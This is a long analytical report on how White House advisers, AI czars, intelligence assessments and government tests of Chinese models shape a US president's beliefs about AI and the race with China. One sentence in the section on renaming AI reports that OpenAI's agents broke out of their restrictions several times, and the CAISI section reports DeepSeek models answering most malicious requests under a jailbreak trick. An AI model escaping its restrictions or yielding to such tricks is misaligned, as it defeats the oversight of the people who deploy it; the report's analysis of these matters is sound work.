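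But Trump may simply have wanted a trade deal, in which case a full NSC might have objected and been overruled. His aides also had an argument for selling the chips. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes a White House focused on market share, where one adviser argued that American sales would take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress.

Even if the second reading is right, it doesn't predict which way a president's belief will move. Huang's access probably weakened the idea that AI chips are the key to a decisive lead, since Trump treated them as something to bargain with. An executive who expects AGI soon could have the opposite effect. With fewer specialists to check what visitors tell him, the president's belief should depend more on who visits, and so should vary more. Consistent with this, Trump promised a decisive AI advantage ten months after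 the chip deal. But during those months, new models that could find weaknesses across computer networks also appeared. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) links the administration's change of approach to these models, so a well-staffed president might have changed course too.

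## OSTP, AI czars and personal access to the president

Trump's cuts to the NSC left more of the work on AI to people with little formal authority. Dean Ball, who wrote most of the administration's AI strategy, explained in his Statecraft interview that OSTP controls no budget and cannot block a policy. It had about 25 or 30 staff when he left in the summer of 2025. Former employees had told him that Biden's OSTP had 150. Ball argued that the smaller office did considerably more, but he never worked in the larger one and offered no measure of their output.

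### Holding the pen

In the first days of Trump's second term, the White House told OSTP to lead the writing of the AI Action Plan, a strategy with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. For most of the next six months, Ball kept the document and decided what went into it. He began the first draft in his first two weeks, and he recalls that by late April it was about 75% like the version Trump announced on July 23, 2025.

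The drafter has power because agencies ask for incompatible changes. Suppose the Pentagon wants a sentence warning that AGI could decide the outcome of a war, and the Commerce Department wants it removed because it might alarm investors. In practice, the drafter chooses. The president then reads one version and may never learn that the two departments disagreed. So an office that cannot give orders can still settle what the government says about AGI.

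Ball also designed the way agencies approved the plan. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, with the paragraph that introduced them, so he was running 20 to 40 separate negotiations at once. He wanted to avoid leaks, delay and objections from career staff he didn't know. Other White House offices received the whole plan about a month before its release. The agencies saw the whole plan only at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to approve only their own parts. He used AI beforehand to simulate their likely objections.

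This was a sensible way to finish a long document on time, but it left the plan's premise largely untested. The plan opens with the claim, which Chiang quotes, that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power." An intelligence analyst or diplomat who doubted this had no formal opportunity to object. March and Simon worried about evidence being lost as a claim moves up an organization. In this case, a claim could reach the president without most agencies having to examine the evidence for it.

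Ball did most of his research before he joined the government. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop ideas and that staff have to arrive with them "fully baked." More than 10,000 public comments on the plan helped, though most of the useful material came from a small number of them. OSTP's advice to a president about AGI therefore depends heavily on whom the White House hires. Its personnel office asked candidates to predict what position Trump would take on an issue and to argue convincingly for their answer, even on subjects they had never discussed with him. Ball admired this as a way to find faithful agents, but it also favors advisers who will tell the president what he already thinks.

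Ball ran the process he describes, and his account is sympathetic to it. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he says he nearly cried at the launch, and he measures success partly by how well people received the plan. But he also reports unflattering details, such as a first interagency meeting that he calls a disaster, and he had nothing obvious to gain by revealing how little of the plan each agency had to approve.

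### A ten-day horizon

Ball told Statecraft that the White House chief of staff's "event horizon is like 10 days" and that anything later is impossibly far away. This is only his impression, but he faced similar time pressure in his own job. On his first day he had 20 or 30 minutes to think about a request, such as how the government should spend $27 million in leftover technology funds. By the end of the first month he had five minutes at most.

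Most claims about AGI are about what will happen over several years, so they get little attention in such an office. An adviser who thinks AGI could arrive in three years has to tie the warning to something happening this week, such as a model's release, a security breach or a summit. Ball gives similar advice for getting anything done in government, which is to set a deadline or, better, arrange an event at which the president will speak. The same careful forecast will probably get too little of a president's attention in a quiet month and may get too much after a dramatic demonstration.

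The plan's most relevant recommendation for judging China's progress is that the intelligence agencies monitor the capabilities of China's leading AI laboratories and report them to policymakers. Ball considered this one of the hardest items to carry out. He had barely worked with those agencies, and his technical knowledge of AI didn't help him get them to act. If an agency stalls and OSTP cannot resolve the matter itself, he said, the remedy is "top cover," meaning a call to the chief of staff. The monitoring would then depend on someone who is thinking about next week, though it needs steady attention for years.

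Secrecy can narrow the advice further. Ball said officials sometimes classify a discussion to limit who can attend, since fewer people have clearances and access to secure rooms. In discussions of AGI, this could exclude the civilian scientists best able to judge a technical claim. He gave no example of this happening with AI.

### David Sacks

A czar has no agency to run, so the position depends even more on the president than OSTP does. Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, had told Statecraft that he opposed government by "czars" whose work overlaps with that of cabinet departments. Trump nevertheless announced in December 2024 that David Sacks, a venture capitalist, would be his AI and cryptocurrency czar.

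Sacks was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work a year, about half the usual number. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) noted that such employees follow looser ethics rules and may take private pay for time they spend working for the government. Warren is a Democrat who opposes the administration, but her description of the rules doesn't depend on her opinion of Sacks. As a technology investor, Sacks had reason to favor light regulation whatever he thought about AGI.

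In August 2025, Sacks declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his argument. He said that people who feared a rapid take-off had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing in different skills. He thought this leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" during a rapid take-off.

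This was fair evidence that no take-off had begun, but weaker evidence about whether one would begin later, when AI could do more of the work of AI research. Sacks partly accepted this. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change." His argument also concerned competition between companies, while a decisive advantage is one that a state holds over other states. The five leading developers he counted were all American, so they could stay level with one another and still pull away from China.

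Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further and wrote that the idea of AGI arriving any time soon had been "disproven," according to *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was arguing against the White House and thought this view was becoming its official position. If Krishnan told Trump the same thing, he was damping, because a period of similar benchmark scores can't disprove a forecast about the next several years.

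Sacks nevertheless kept warning about a race with China. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports that in January he equated calls for stronger safety measures with giving up the race. Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026) reports that in June Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and said that overregulation could lose it. These views are consistent if winning means gaining a larger share of the world market. But a president who often hears that the lead is small and easily lost may conclude that losing it would be decisive, even if his adviser never says so.

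### The council and the telephone

Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. He became a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of experts from industry and universities. Reuters reported that on the council he could make recommendations on more than AI. The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and Ball's former boss. According to The Daily Signal, the members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

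Experts have long complained that this council has too little influence, but its members may not need it to reach the president. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, with chief executives around him for the photographs, but he called off the signing a few hours before. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had each spoken with him between the previous night and that morning. White House officials had described some of their plans for overseeing AI to executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in late April, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026), so companies had several weeks to prepare objections.

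The three phone calls may not have been what stopped the order. The anonymous source who told Axios that Sacks "hated" it said the main reason for the delay was Trump's own dislike of regulation. That source was hardly neutral, however, and dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted." Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He may have believed this before anyone called, or his callers may have reminded him of it when it could affect his decision.

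The delay was also short. Trump signed an order on the subject on June 2, and it still gave the Treasury Department a leading role, one of the features an industry source had questioned. Horizon says that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach that the order took. People with personal access to Trump were able to disrupt the signing, but the officials who worked in the White House every day kept much of what they wanted.

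The czar's post then seems to have stayed empty until October. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that influence had moved to Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Ryan Baasch, an aide at the National Economic Council who was continuing Sacks's and Krishnan's work. Krishnan and a senior adviser to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were about to leave. Axios described these departures as draining the White House of technical expertise.

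### The renaming of AI

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown so that developers could evaluate new models properly, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. OpenAI's agents had also broken out of their restrictions several times. Executives had another chance to influence Trump on September 29, when he hosted a lunch for technology leaders and officials. The 31 guests included Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Afterward, Trump praised self-regulation.

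The same day, the president signed the order directing agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence". He had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc reports that the president then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

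Stanciuc describes two pages that Trump posted from the document, with his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Amodei and Huang. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes a separate accord that technology leaders signed, so the signatures may belong to that. Either way, they are evidence that executives were willing to be publicly associated with the occasion, but not that an executive suggested the new name, which Trump had already used in public.

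The episode suggests that Trump does not do whatever executives with access ask. Amodei and Musk were at the lunch and wanted a slowdown, but Trump rejected one. In May, by contrast, Sacks wanted what Trump was already inclined to do, so access may work best for people who agree with the president.

The new name could make it harder to warn Trump about AI. An official who wants to tell him about machines far more capable than the best human minds now has to explain that these are different from the "Super Intelligence" the official's agency already uses. The name probably won't make Trump think AI is more powerful, since he chose it himself.

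### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Since October 4, 2026, when Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, Jay Clayton has been the administration's second AI czar. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, lists the people who serve with him:

- The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
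- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member, alongside Vance and Bessent.
- Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advise from outside the government.

None of them made a career in AI research. Clayton is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and then served as chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He became Director of National Intelligence on August 3, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump Taps Wall Street ‘Adult in the Room’ to Quell DC Uproar* (2026) had already described him in June as one of the few people Trump turned to when in trouble.

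The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its deadline is around February 1, 2027, if the count began with the announcement. It reports to Trump and Wiles. Under its charter, it must plan for AI-enabled threats to society while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture." It must also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches and recommend what agencies can do under existing law. None of these tasks requires the force to decide whether AGI would give a state a decisive advantage. The force's members could raise the question anyway, since four months is a long time by the standards of Wiles's office, but Kupor has said that the aim isn't to write a "Ph.D. dissertation."

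The force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, all of which Trump named in his announcement, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The companies know the most about what their unreleased models can do. The other groups can say more about harm at home than about the balance of power with China.

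### What the factions disagree about

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places Bessent and Wiles on one side of the administration's main dispute and Sacks and Michael on the other. Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael worry that a slowdown or new rules would reduce competition among the leading developers. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win.

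Kupor had an obvious reason to deny a split two days after Trump created the force. But he may be right that there is no split over the race, because the two factions mainly disagree about oversight. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Bessent's concern came partly from banks, which warned him that advanced models could endanger the systems that move money between them. This fits Schub's finding that an adviser's office predicts the kind of information he brings. A Treasury secretary hears about payment systems, and he can convince a president that AI is dangerous without discussing whether it would let one country dominate another.

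The accounts of Bessent's part also come from people inside the dispute. In *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) cite anonymous officials who said Bessent was frustrated that Cairncross was moving too slowly after Anthropic released its Mythos model. Axios's sources said Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. The reports agree that the two men clashed, which is more reliable than either side's account of who was at fault, since each has reason to blame the other.

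Reporters also disagree about Sacks. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) says he backed the idea of a slowdown, while Curi describes him as wary of one. The remark NPR quotes can fit both descriptions. Sacks told the technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," which could mean that companies may slow down if they like but shouldn't ask the government to make everyone do it. He had objected in August to what he called Amodei's "DMV for AI," a reference to the offices that license American drivers, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

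### Does the office matter, or only the person?

Sacks and Clayton held the same informal title but gave different public messages. Sacks argued that the feared take-off to AGI wasn't happening, which would lower a president's belief that one developer could suddenly win everything. Clayton has called AI a national security issue and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." His message leans toward amplifying that belief, although being first could matter a great deal without being decisive. Clayton's job gives him more intelligence about rivals than Sacks's did, so he may have better evidence for his concern than outsiders can see.

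The evidence suggests that the person matters more than the title. Sacks was still speaking to Trump about AI policy two months after he gave up the post, and Trump was turning to Clayton for help before Clayton held any intelligence job. Leaving the post doesn't seem to have changed Sacks's opinions either, since he was as opposed to new rules in the summer of 2026 as he had been in the White House. Based on Allison's slogan, one would expect an adviser's views to change somewhat with his job, but Sacks's interests as an investor didn't change when his government job did.

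The way presidents choose czars may still produce a tendency to defer to the president. A czar without a department needs the president's favor to get anything done, so he has little reason to challenge a belief the president has stated publicly. Trump has committed himself to keeping America ahead, and both of his czars have supported that aim. Clayton told CNBC that no American should consider a slowdown a good strategy. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Clayton was getting mostly good reviews in Washington after two weeks, but those reviews came from people who may have to work with him.

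Two czars are too few to distinguish the effect of the office from the effects of the men who held it, especially since AI improved a great deal between their appointments. If the office has a consistent effect, it probably strengthens whatever the president already believes about the AI race and leaves the czar free to form his own view of AGI. If a czar told Trump that being first mattered less than Trump thought, and kept the job, that would be good evidence against this.

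## Published assessments by US intelligence agencies

As Director of National Intelligence (DNI), Clayton is also responsible for the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires every year and which is the fullest public account of what American intelligence agencies think about foreign AI. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March when Tulsi Gabbard was director, called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. Its passage on AI doesn't mention AGI. It comes closest to describing a decisive advantage when it says that leadership in AI gives America a "first-mover advantage."

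### How analysts reach a judgment

Intelligence agencies collect evidence about foreign AI from informants, intercepted messages, satellite images and scientific papers, and an analyst drafts an assessment from it. Analysts at other agencies then review the draft, a step called coordination, and can ask for changes or record a dissent. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, manages this process for the most formal assessments and also prepares the Annual Threat Assessment.

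Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for US intelligence analysis. Congress called for common standards in 2004, after the agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and ODNI issued the directive in 2007. Analysis must be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgments.

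The directive also gives probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" and "probably" mean 55% to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. Confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst could judge that a Chinese laboratory will probably match the best American model within a year, but have low confidence in that judgment. Analysts may not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

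Most of these steps favor cautious claims about AGI. Collectors can't steal a document that reveals when AGI will arrive, since nobody knows. Drafters have to label their assumptions, and a forecast of AGI consists almost entirely of assumptions. Coordination between agencies can then make the assessment vaguer. Suppose one agency sees a 20% chance that AGI would be decisive in a war and another sees a 60% chance. They could publish both numbers, but it is easier to agree that AI will have "a significant impact on national security," a phrase from the 2026 foreword that is consistent with both estimates.

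The published assessments sometimes record disagreements between agencies. The previous edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), attributes to the CIA the view that Covid-19 more likely came from research, and also includes the rival hypothesis. The AI passages in both editions record no disagreement, either because the agencies agreed about AI or because they settled on wording that hid their differences.

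The rules allow analysts to write about AGI. Under Directive 203, considering alternatives matters most when analysts are forecasting trends or when an improbable event could have a large impact. An analyst who saw a one-in-ten chance of a decisive Chinese AGI would therefore have good reason to write about it. Coordination among agencies doesn't guarantee caution, since they also coordinated the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq.

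A simpler explanation for AGI's absence is that the assessment mainly covers threats "during the next year," so an agency that expects AGI in 2030 could leave it out. But the agencies look much further ahead for threats they can count. They expect the number of missiles that could strike the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they offer no comparable projection for AI.

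### The wording from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the agencies treated AI as one of many new technologies. *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment* (Haines, 2023) grouped emerging technologies with climate change and terrorism as problems that cross borders. The agencies' main technological concerns about China in that year's assessment were competition and theft, according to WTTL's *Intelligence Threat Assessment Released* (2023).

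*Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) reported that a year later the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading so quickly that companies and governments would struggle to shape norms for them. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the three most recent editions of the annual report and finds AI far more prominent in the latest.

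| Edition | On AI | On China |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One of several emerging technologies | The top threat to American technological competitiveness |
| 2024 | AI is "moving into its industrial age" | New materials or chemical weapons designed with AI might strengthen the Chinese or Russian military |
| 2025 | Discussed inside the chapters on rival states | "Almost certainly" has a strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030" |
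| 2026 | Has its own heading, ahead of military, cyber and nuclear threats | The "most capable competitor," which aims to replace America as global AI leader by 2030 |

The only date in the last two editions' AI passages is 2030, which is a deadline for China's ambition, not a forecast of AGI. China's government had announced a 2030 goal for AI leadership in a public plan in 2017. So in 2025 the agencies used their strongest probability term, "almost certainly," for something China had already largely made public. They didn't say how likely the strategy was to succeed, or what China could do to other countries if it did.

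The 2026 passage on AI contains no "probably," "likely" or other term from Directive 203's scale, and no confidence level. Some statements are plain assertions, such as that AI's impact will grow, while others are that AI "has the potential" to help design weapons or guide cyber operations. A reader can't tell whether the agencies think that potential has a 10% or a 90% chance of mattering. Elsewhere in the same document, they judge that China "probably" will seek unification with Taiwan short of conflict in 2026.

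The agencies wrote that the first countries with quantum computers will gain "an extraordinary technological advantage," partly because such machines could break today's encryption. This is stronger than anything they wrote about AI, even though no country had yet built a machine that could break that encryption and the agencies called the timing unclear. They are therefore sometimes willing to claim that a future technology could give one state a large lead. They may find such a claim easier to agree on when they can explain how the technology would produce the lead, and nobody has an equally specific account of how AGI would let one state win a contest with another.

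The assessment can also change with the president's policies. AI-made disinformation drew much comment at the 2024 hearing, but Defense One found no meaningful mention of it in the 2026 edition or at that year's hearing. By then, the Trump administration had dismantled government efforts against misinformation. The 2026 edition also credits Trump by name with success at the Mexican border, and Gabbard told senators that its structure followed the priorities in his National Security Strategy. This is roughly what Rovner's theory predicts, though a change in the topics covered is weaker evidence of politicization than a change in judgments would be.

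Two small edits in the foreword may matter more for AI. The 2025 foreword described the report as an "official, coordinated evaluation" that the National Intelligence Council had worked on with "foreign and external partners and experts." The 2026 foreword omits the word "coordinated" and the mention of outside experts. An editor may simply have shortened the text, but if the council did consult fewer outsiders, it lost advice from people who know the most about frontier AI.

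A review in The National Interest (2026) criticized the assessment for hedging on current cyber operations and on the most likely Taiwan crisis. It did not complain of hedging on AGI, and it approved of the assessment's attention to AI. The assessment quickly became outdated because it used information available by March 14, a few weeks before Anthropic's Mythos model changed how several senior officials thought about AI.

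### What the director read aloud

The public claim about China became weaker when Gabbard presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18. The written statement for that hearing (ODNI, 2026) repeats that China aims to be the global AI leader by 2030, and warns of dangers that would remain "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) leaves out both points, but still calls China the most capable competitor.

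Gabbard may have been short of time, or she may not have wanted to talk on live television about China overtaking America. She also changed the passage on Iran. According to the written text, Iran had made no effort to rebuild its capacity to enrich uranium since the American strikes of 2025, but she told the senators that before the 2026 war Iran was trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear sites. The cuts therefore aren't evidence of a particular reluctance to discuss AI, but they show how much of a written assessment can be left out when it is presented aloud. Trump preferred spoken briefings in his first term.

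A claim can also get stronger as it is passed on. Defense One reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" extortion operation that used an AI tool in August 2025, but both versions of her opening statement attribute the operation only to "cyber actors."

The published assessments don't show what the president hears in private. The council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. The classified papers could contain a forecast of AGI, a dissent or a much lower opinion of China's laboratories, or they could be just as vague as the public ones. The public version goes to Congress and the press, so the agencies have to protect their sources and avoid embarrassing the White House. Those pressures would not all push a classified estimate in the same direction.

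### Who studies foreign AI

NSPM-11 directs the DNI to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI, from chips and data to models and their uses, and on foreign governments' AI policies. The White House set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for many other tasks in the memorandum but none for this one. It also didn't ask for an estimate of how close China is to AGI or what a lead would be worth.

The order is about foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. If agencies interpret the order narrowly, they will report a Chinese laboratory's successes and neglect its failures, although a failed training run may reveal just as much about who is ahead. A president who heard only about the successes would probably become too sure that the race is close.

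Several agencies share the work:

- ODNI sets priorities for the others, and its National Intelligence Council writes the judgments they hold in common.
- The CIA recruits informants and employs many of the analysts who write for the president. Horizon expects its work on AI to involve the directorates for digital innovation and for science and technology, as well as several mission centers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. Its AI Security Center also helps American companies protect their models, so it may learn what foreign hackers are trying to steal.
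- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces, and would be a natural place to judge whether China's military could use a more capable model.

ODNI has lost many of the people who would bring this work together. *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues) quotes an unnamed US official who called the National Intelligence Council "severely understaffed." Gabbard had planned to cut ODNI's workforce of about 2,000 by 40%. Bill Pulte, the housing official who ran ODNI for 40 days before Clayton, announced in July 2026 that five rounds of dismissals had removed about 30% of its staff.

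These figures probably overstate the loss to US intelligence as a whole. CNN couldn't confirm them, and many of the people Pulte claimed to have fired had only returned to the agencies that had lent them. Members of both parties thought the office had grown too large. But a CIA analyst who goes back to the CIA no longer helps several agencies reach a common view. The official also told Lillis and colleagues that ODNI had become a posting to avoid, so it may struggle to recruit the few intelligence officers who understand AI.

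Outsiders know less about the staff's AI skills than about staff numbers. NSPM-11 refers to a "capability gap" between the AI models available to the public and those available to national security staff. If analysts have had weaker models at work than the public has at home, some of them may have an outdated idea of what AI can do. The memorandum also ordered a curriculum, due around October 3, 2026, to teach staff about the abilities and limits of frontier AI. Horizon describes a severe shortage of people who understand both AI and security, although it was recruiting for its own fellowship when it wrote this.

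### Chips, algorithms and intentions

Even a well-staffed agency would learn more about some parts of China's AI effort than others. Advanced chips come from a few factories, which need machines from even fewer suppliers, and shipments leave records. A large data center needs land, cooling equipment and a grid connection, which take months to put in place, and satellites can photograph the site throughout. They can also photograph power plants, which are even larger.

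A new algorithm leaves much less to observe than a data center does. A researcher who finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power may record it in a few pages of code, and the data center will look the same in satellite images. To learn of the discovery, an intelligence agency would need an informant, an intercepted message or a published paper, and then someone able to recognize its importance.

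Suppose analysts estimate that a Chinese laboratory has 100,000 advanced chips, give or take 10%, but know only that its algorithms are somewhere between half and twice as efficient as American ones. The laboratory could then do as much as an American one with anywhere from 45,000 chips (90,000 × 0.5) to 220,000 (110,000 × 2). A perfect count of the chips would narrow this range only to between 50,000 and 200,000, because most of the uncertainty is about the algorithms.

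The 2025 assessment is more specific about chips than about AI models. The agencies reported that China had made 7-nanometer chips and held 39.3% of the world's capacity for older logic chips. They described a "boom" in Chinese AI models, with a large number emerging. They named no company in that passage, although DeepSeek had startled investors two months earlier, and the text doesn't show whether they had anticipated DeepSeek.

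Chinese companies publish many of their models, which makes part of the agencies' work easier because anyone can download and test them. But a published model was finished some time ago, so testing it gives little idea of what the company is training now or has decided to keep secret.

Intentions are even harder to assess, though the agencies are willing to judge them when they have enough information. In 2026, they assessed that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. An invasion would require orders, exercises and ships, so planning one would produce evidence. But Xi Jinping may have no plan for AGI that the agencies could discover, because he may not expect AGI soon or may not have decided what he would do with it.

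A president therefore has good information about the inputs to AI but poor information about its results. If he treats a count of chips as a measure of the AI race, he will be too confident about who is winning. If his country has more chips, that error could reassure him, or persuade him that adding more would make its lead decisive.

### An intelligence chief who also makes policy

*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton's second post puts him in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and economics. That is unusual work for someone who also supervises the analysts who study foreign AI.

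One advantage is that the czar's post gives Clayton direct access to Trump on AI. When Clayton took office, CIA Director John Ratcliffe was already acting as Trump's main intelligence adviser, and current and former officials told Lillis and colleagues that Clayton would probably preside over ODNI's decline. As czar, Clayton could question an analyst about an important finding on a Chinese laboratory that morning and brief the president himself, without the finding passing through several rounds of summaries.

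Clayton might also be able to compare the two countries better than either of his offices could alone. American intelligence agencies don't normally assess what American companies have built, so they can describe China's progress but not the size of America's lead. As czar, he can ask OpenAI or Anthropic about unreleased models. Former officials have described ODNI's authority to combine foreign and domestic intelligence as one of its distinctive strengths, and ODNI now has a reason to use that authority on AI.

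Analysts may write what suits the policy. Suppose an analyst concludes that Chinese laboratories are far enough behind for America to slow down for six months at little risk. The paper would have to go to Clayton, the director, who has publicly rejected a slowdown. He could limit its influence without suppressing it, by asking for another round of coordination or leaving it out of a meeting. More likely, the analyst would anticipate this and choose a safer subject. If Rovner is right, Trump's public commitment to winning the AI race adds to the pressure on analysts.

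In May 2025, Gabbard dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy, weeks after the council had contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government directed the gang Tren de Aragua. Her office said she was fighting politicization. Whatever her motive, the dismissals gave analysts a reason to worry about issuing unwelcome judgments.

Directive 203 gives analysts some protection, including an ombudsman who hears complaints about bias. The ombudsman works in ODNI, though, so an analyst who thinks the director is distorting work on AI has to complain to someone in the director's own office. The law requires a DNI to have "extensive national security expertise," according to PBS News' *What to know about Jay Clayton*. Clayton prosecuted terrorism cases but has little formal experience in intelligence, and at his confirmation hearing he avoided saying that Joe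 Biden had won the 2020 election. Several Democrats took this as a sign that he might slant intelligence to suit Trump.

The weakness of Clayton's office may limit the damage. Ratcliffe has his own access to Trump, so a frank CIA paper could still reach the president through him. But Ratcliffe also depends on Trump's favor, and he has less reason to challenge Clayton on AI now that Trump has assigned the subject to Clayton.

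Combining the posts probably makes intelligence about AI reach Trump faster and contradict him less often. The next Annual Threat Assessment, due in early 2027, will provide some evidence. Trump promised a "decisive and enduring" AI advantage in June 2026, after the last edition appeared. If the agencies adopt the word "decisive" and explain what new evidence changed their minds, as Directive 203 requires, the reason could be AI's progress during 2026. If they adopt it without an explanation, political pressure is the more likely reason.

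## Government tests of Chinese AI models

Intelligence agencies can see little of what happens inside a Chinese laboratory, but anyone can test the models it publishes. The US government tests them mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In the new name, "Super Intelligence" means AI in general.

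### How a model becomes a number

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and a model is "open-weight" if anyone can download them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. They didn't use Z.ai's service, so the company didn't see their questions. They also repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published, to make sure that a mistake in their setup wasn't lowering the model's scores.

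Testers next choose benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The public ones may have been in a model's training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISI, told FedScoop that governments therefore need questions that are new to every model. CAISI has a private benchmark called PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language.

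For programming and hacking tasks, the model works as an agent. It issues a command, reads the computer's response and continues until it finishes or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A larger budget allows more attempts, so the testers' choice of budget can change the score. The testers use versions of the American models without some of the usual safeguards, because otherwise a refusal could look like a lack of skill.

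To turn scores into a lag, CAISI (2026) used a method from school exams, item response theory, in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j. The chance that the model solves the task is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI reported that V4 Pro lagged by about eight months, because its closest American match, GPT-5, had come out that much earlier.

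The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it can't show that a model is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking. The score depends on how much each subject counts, and CAISI weighted hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally.

### Five evaluations

CAISI began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed American investors and politicians in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8%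 for the American models.

In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also performed unevenly. It scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

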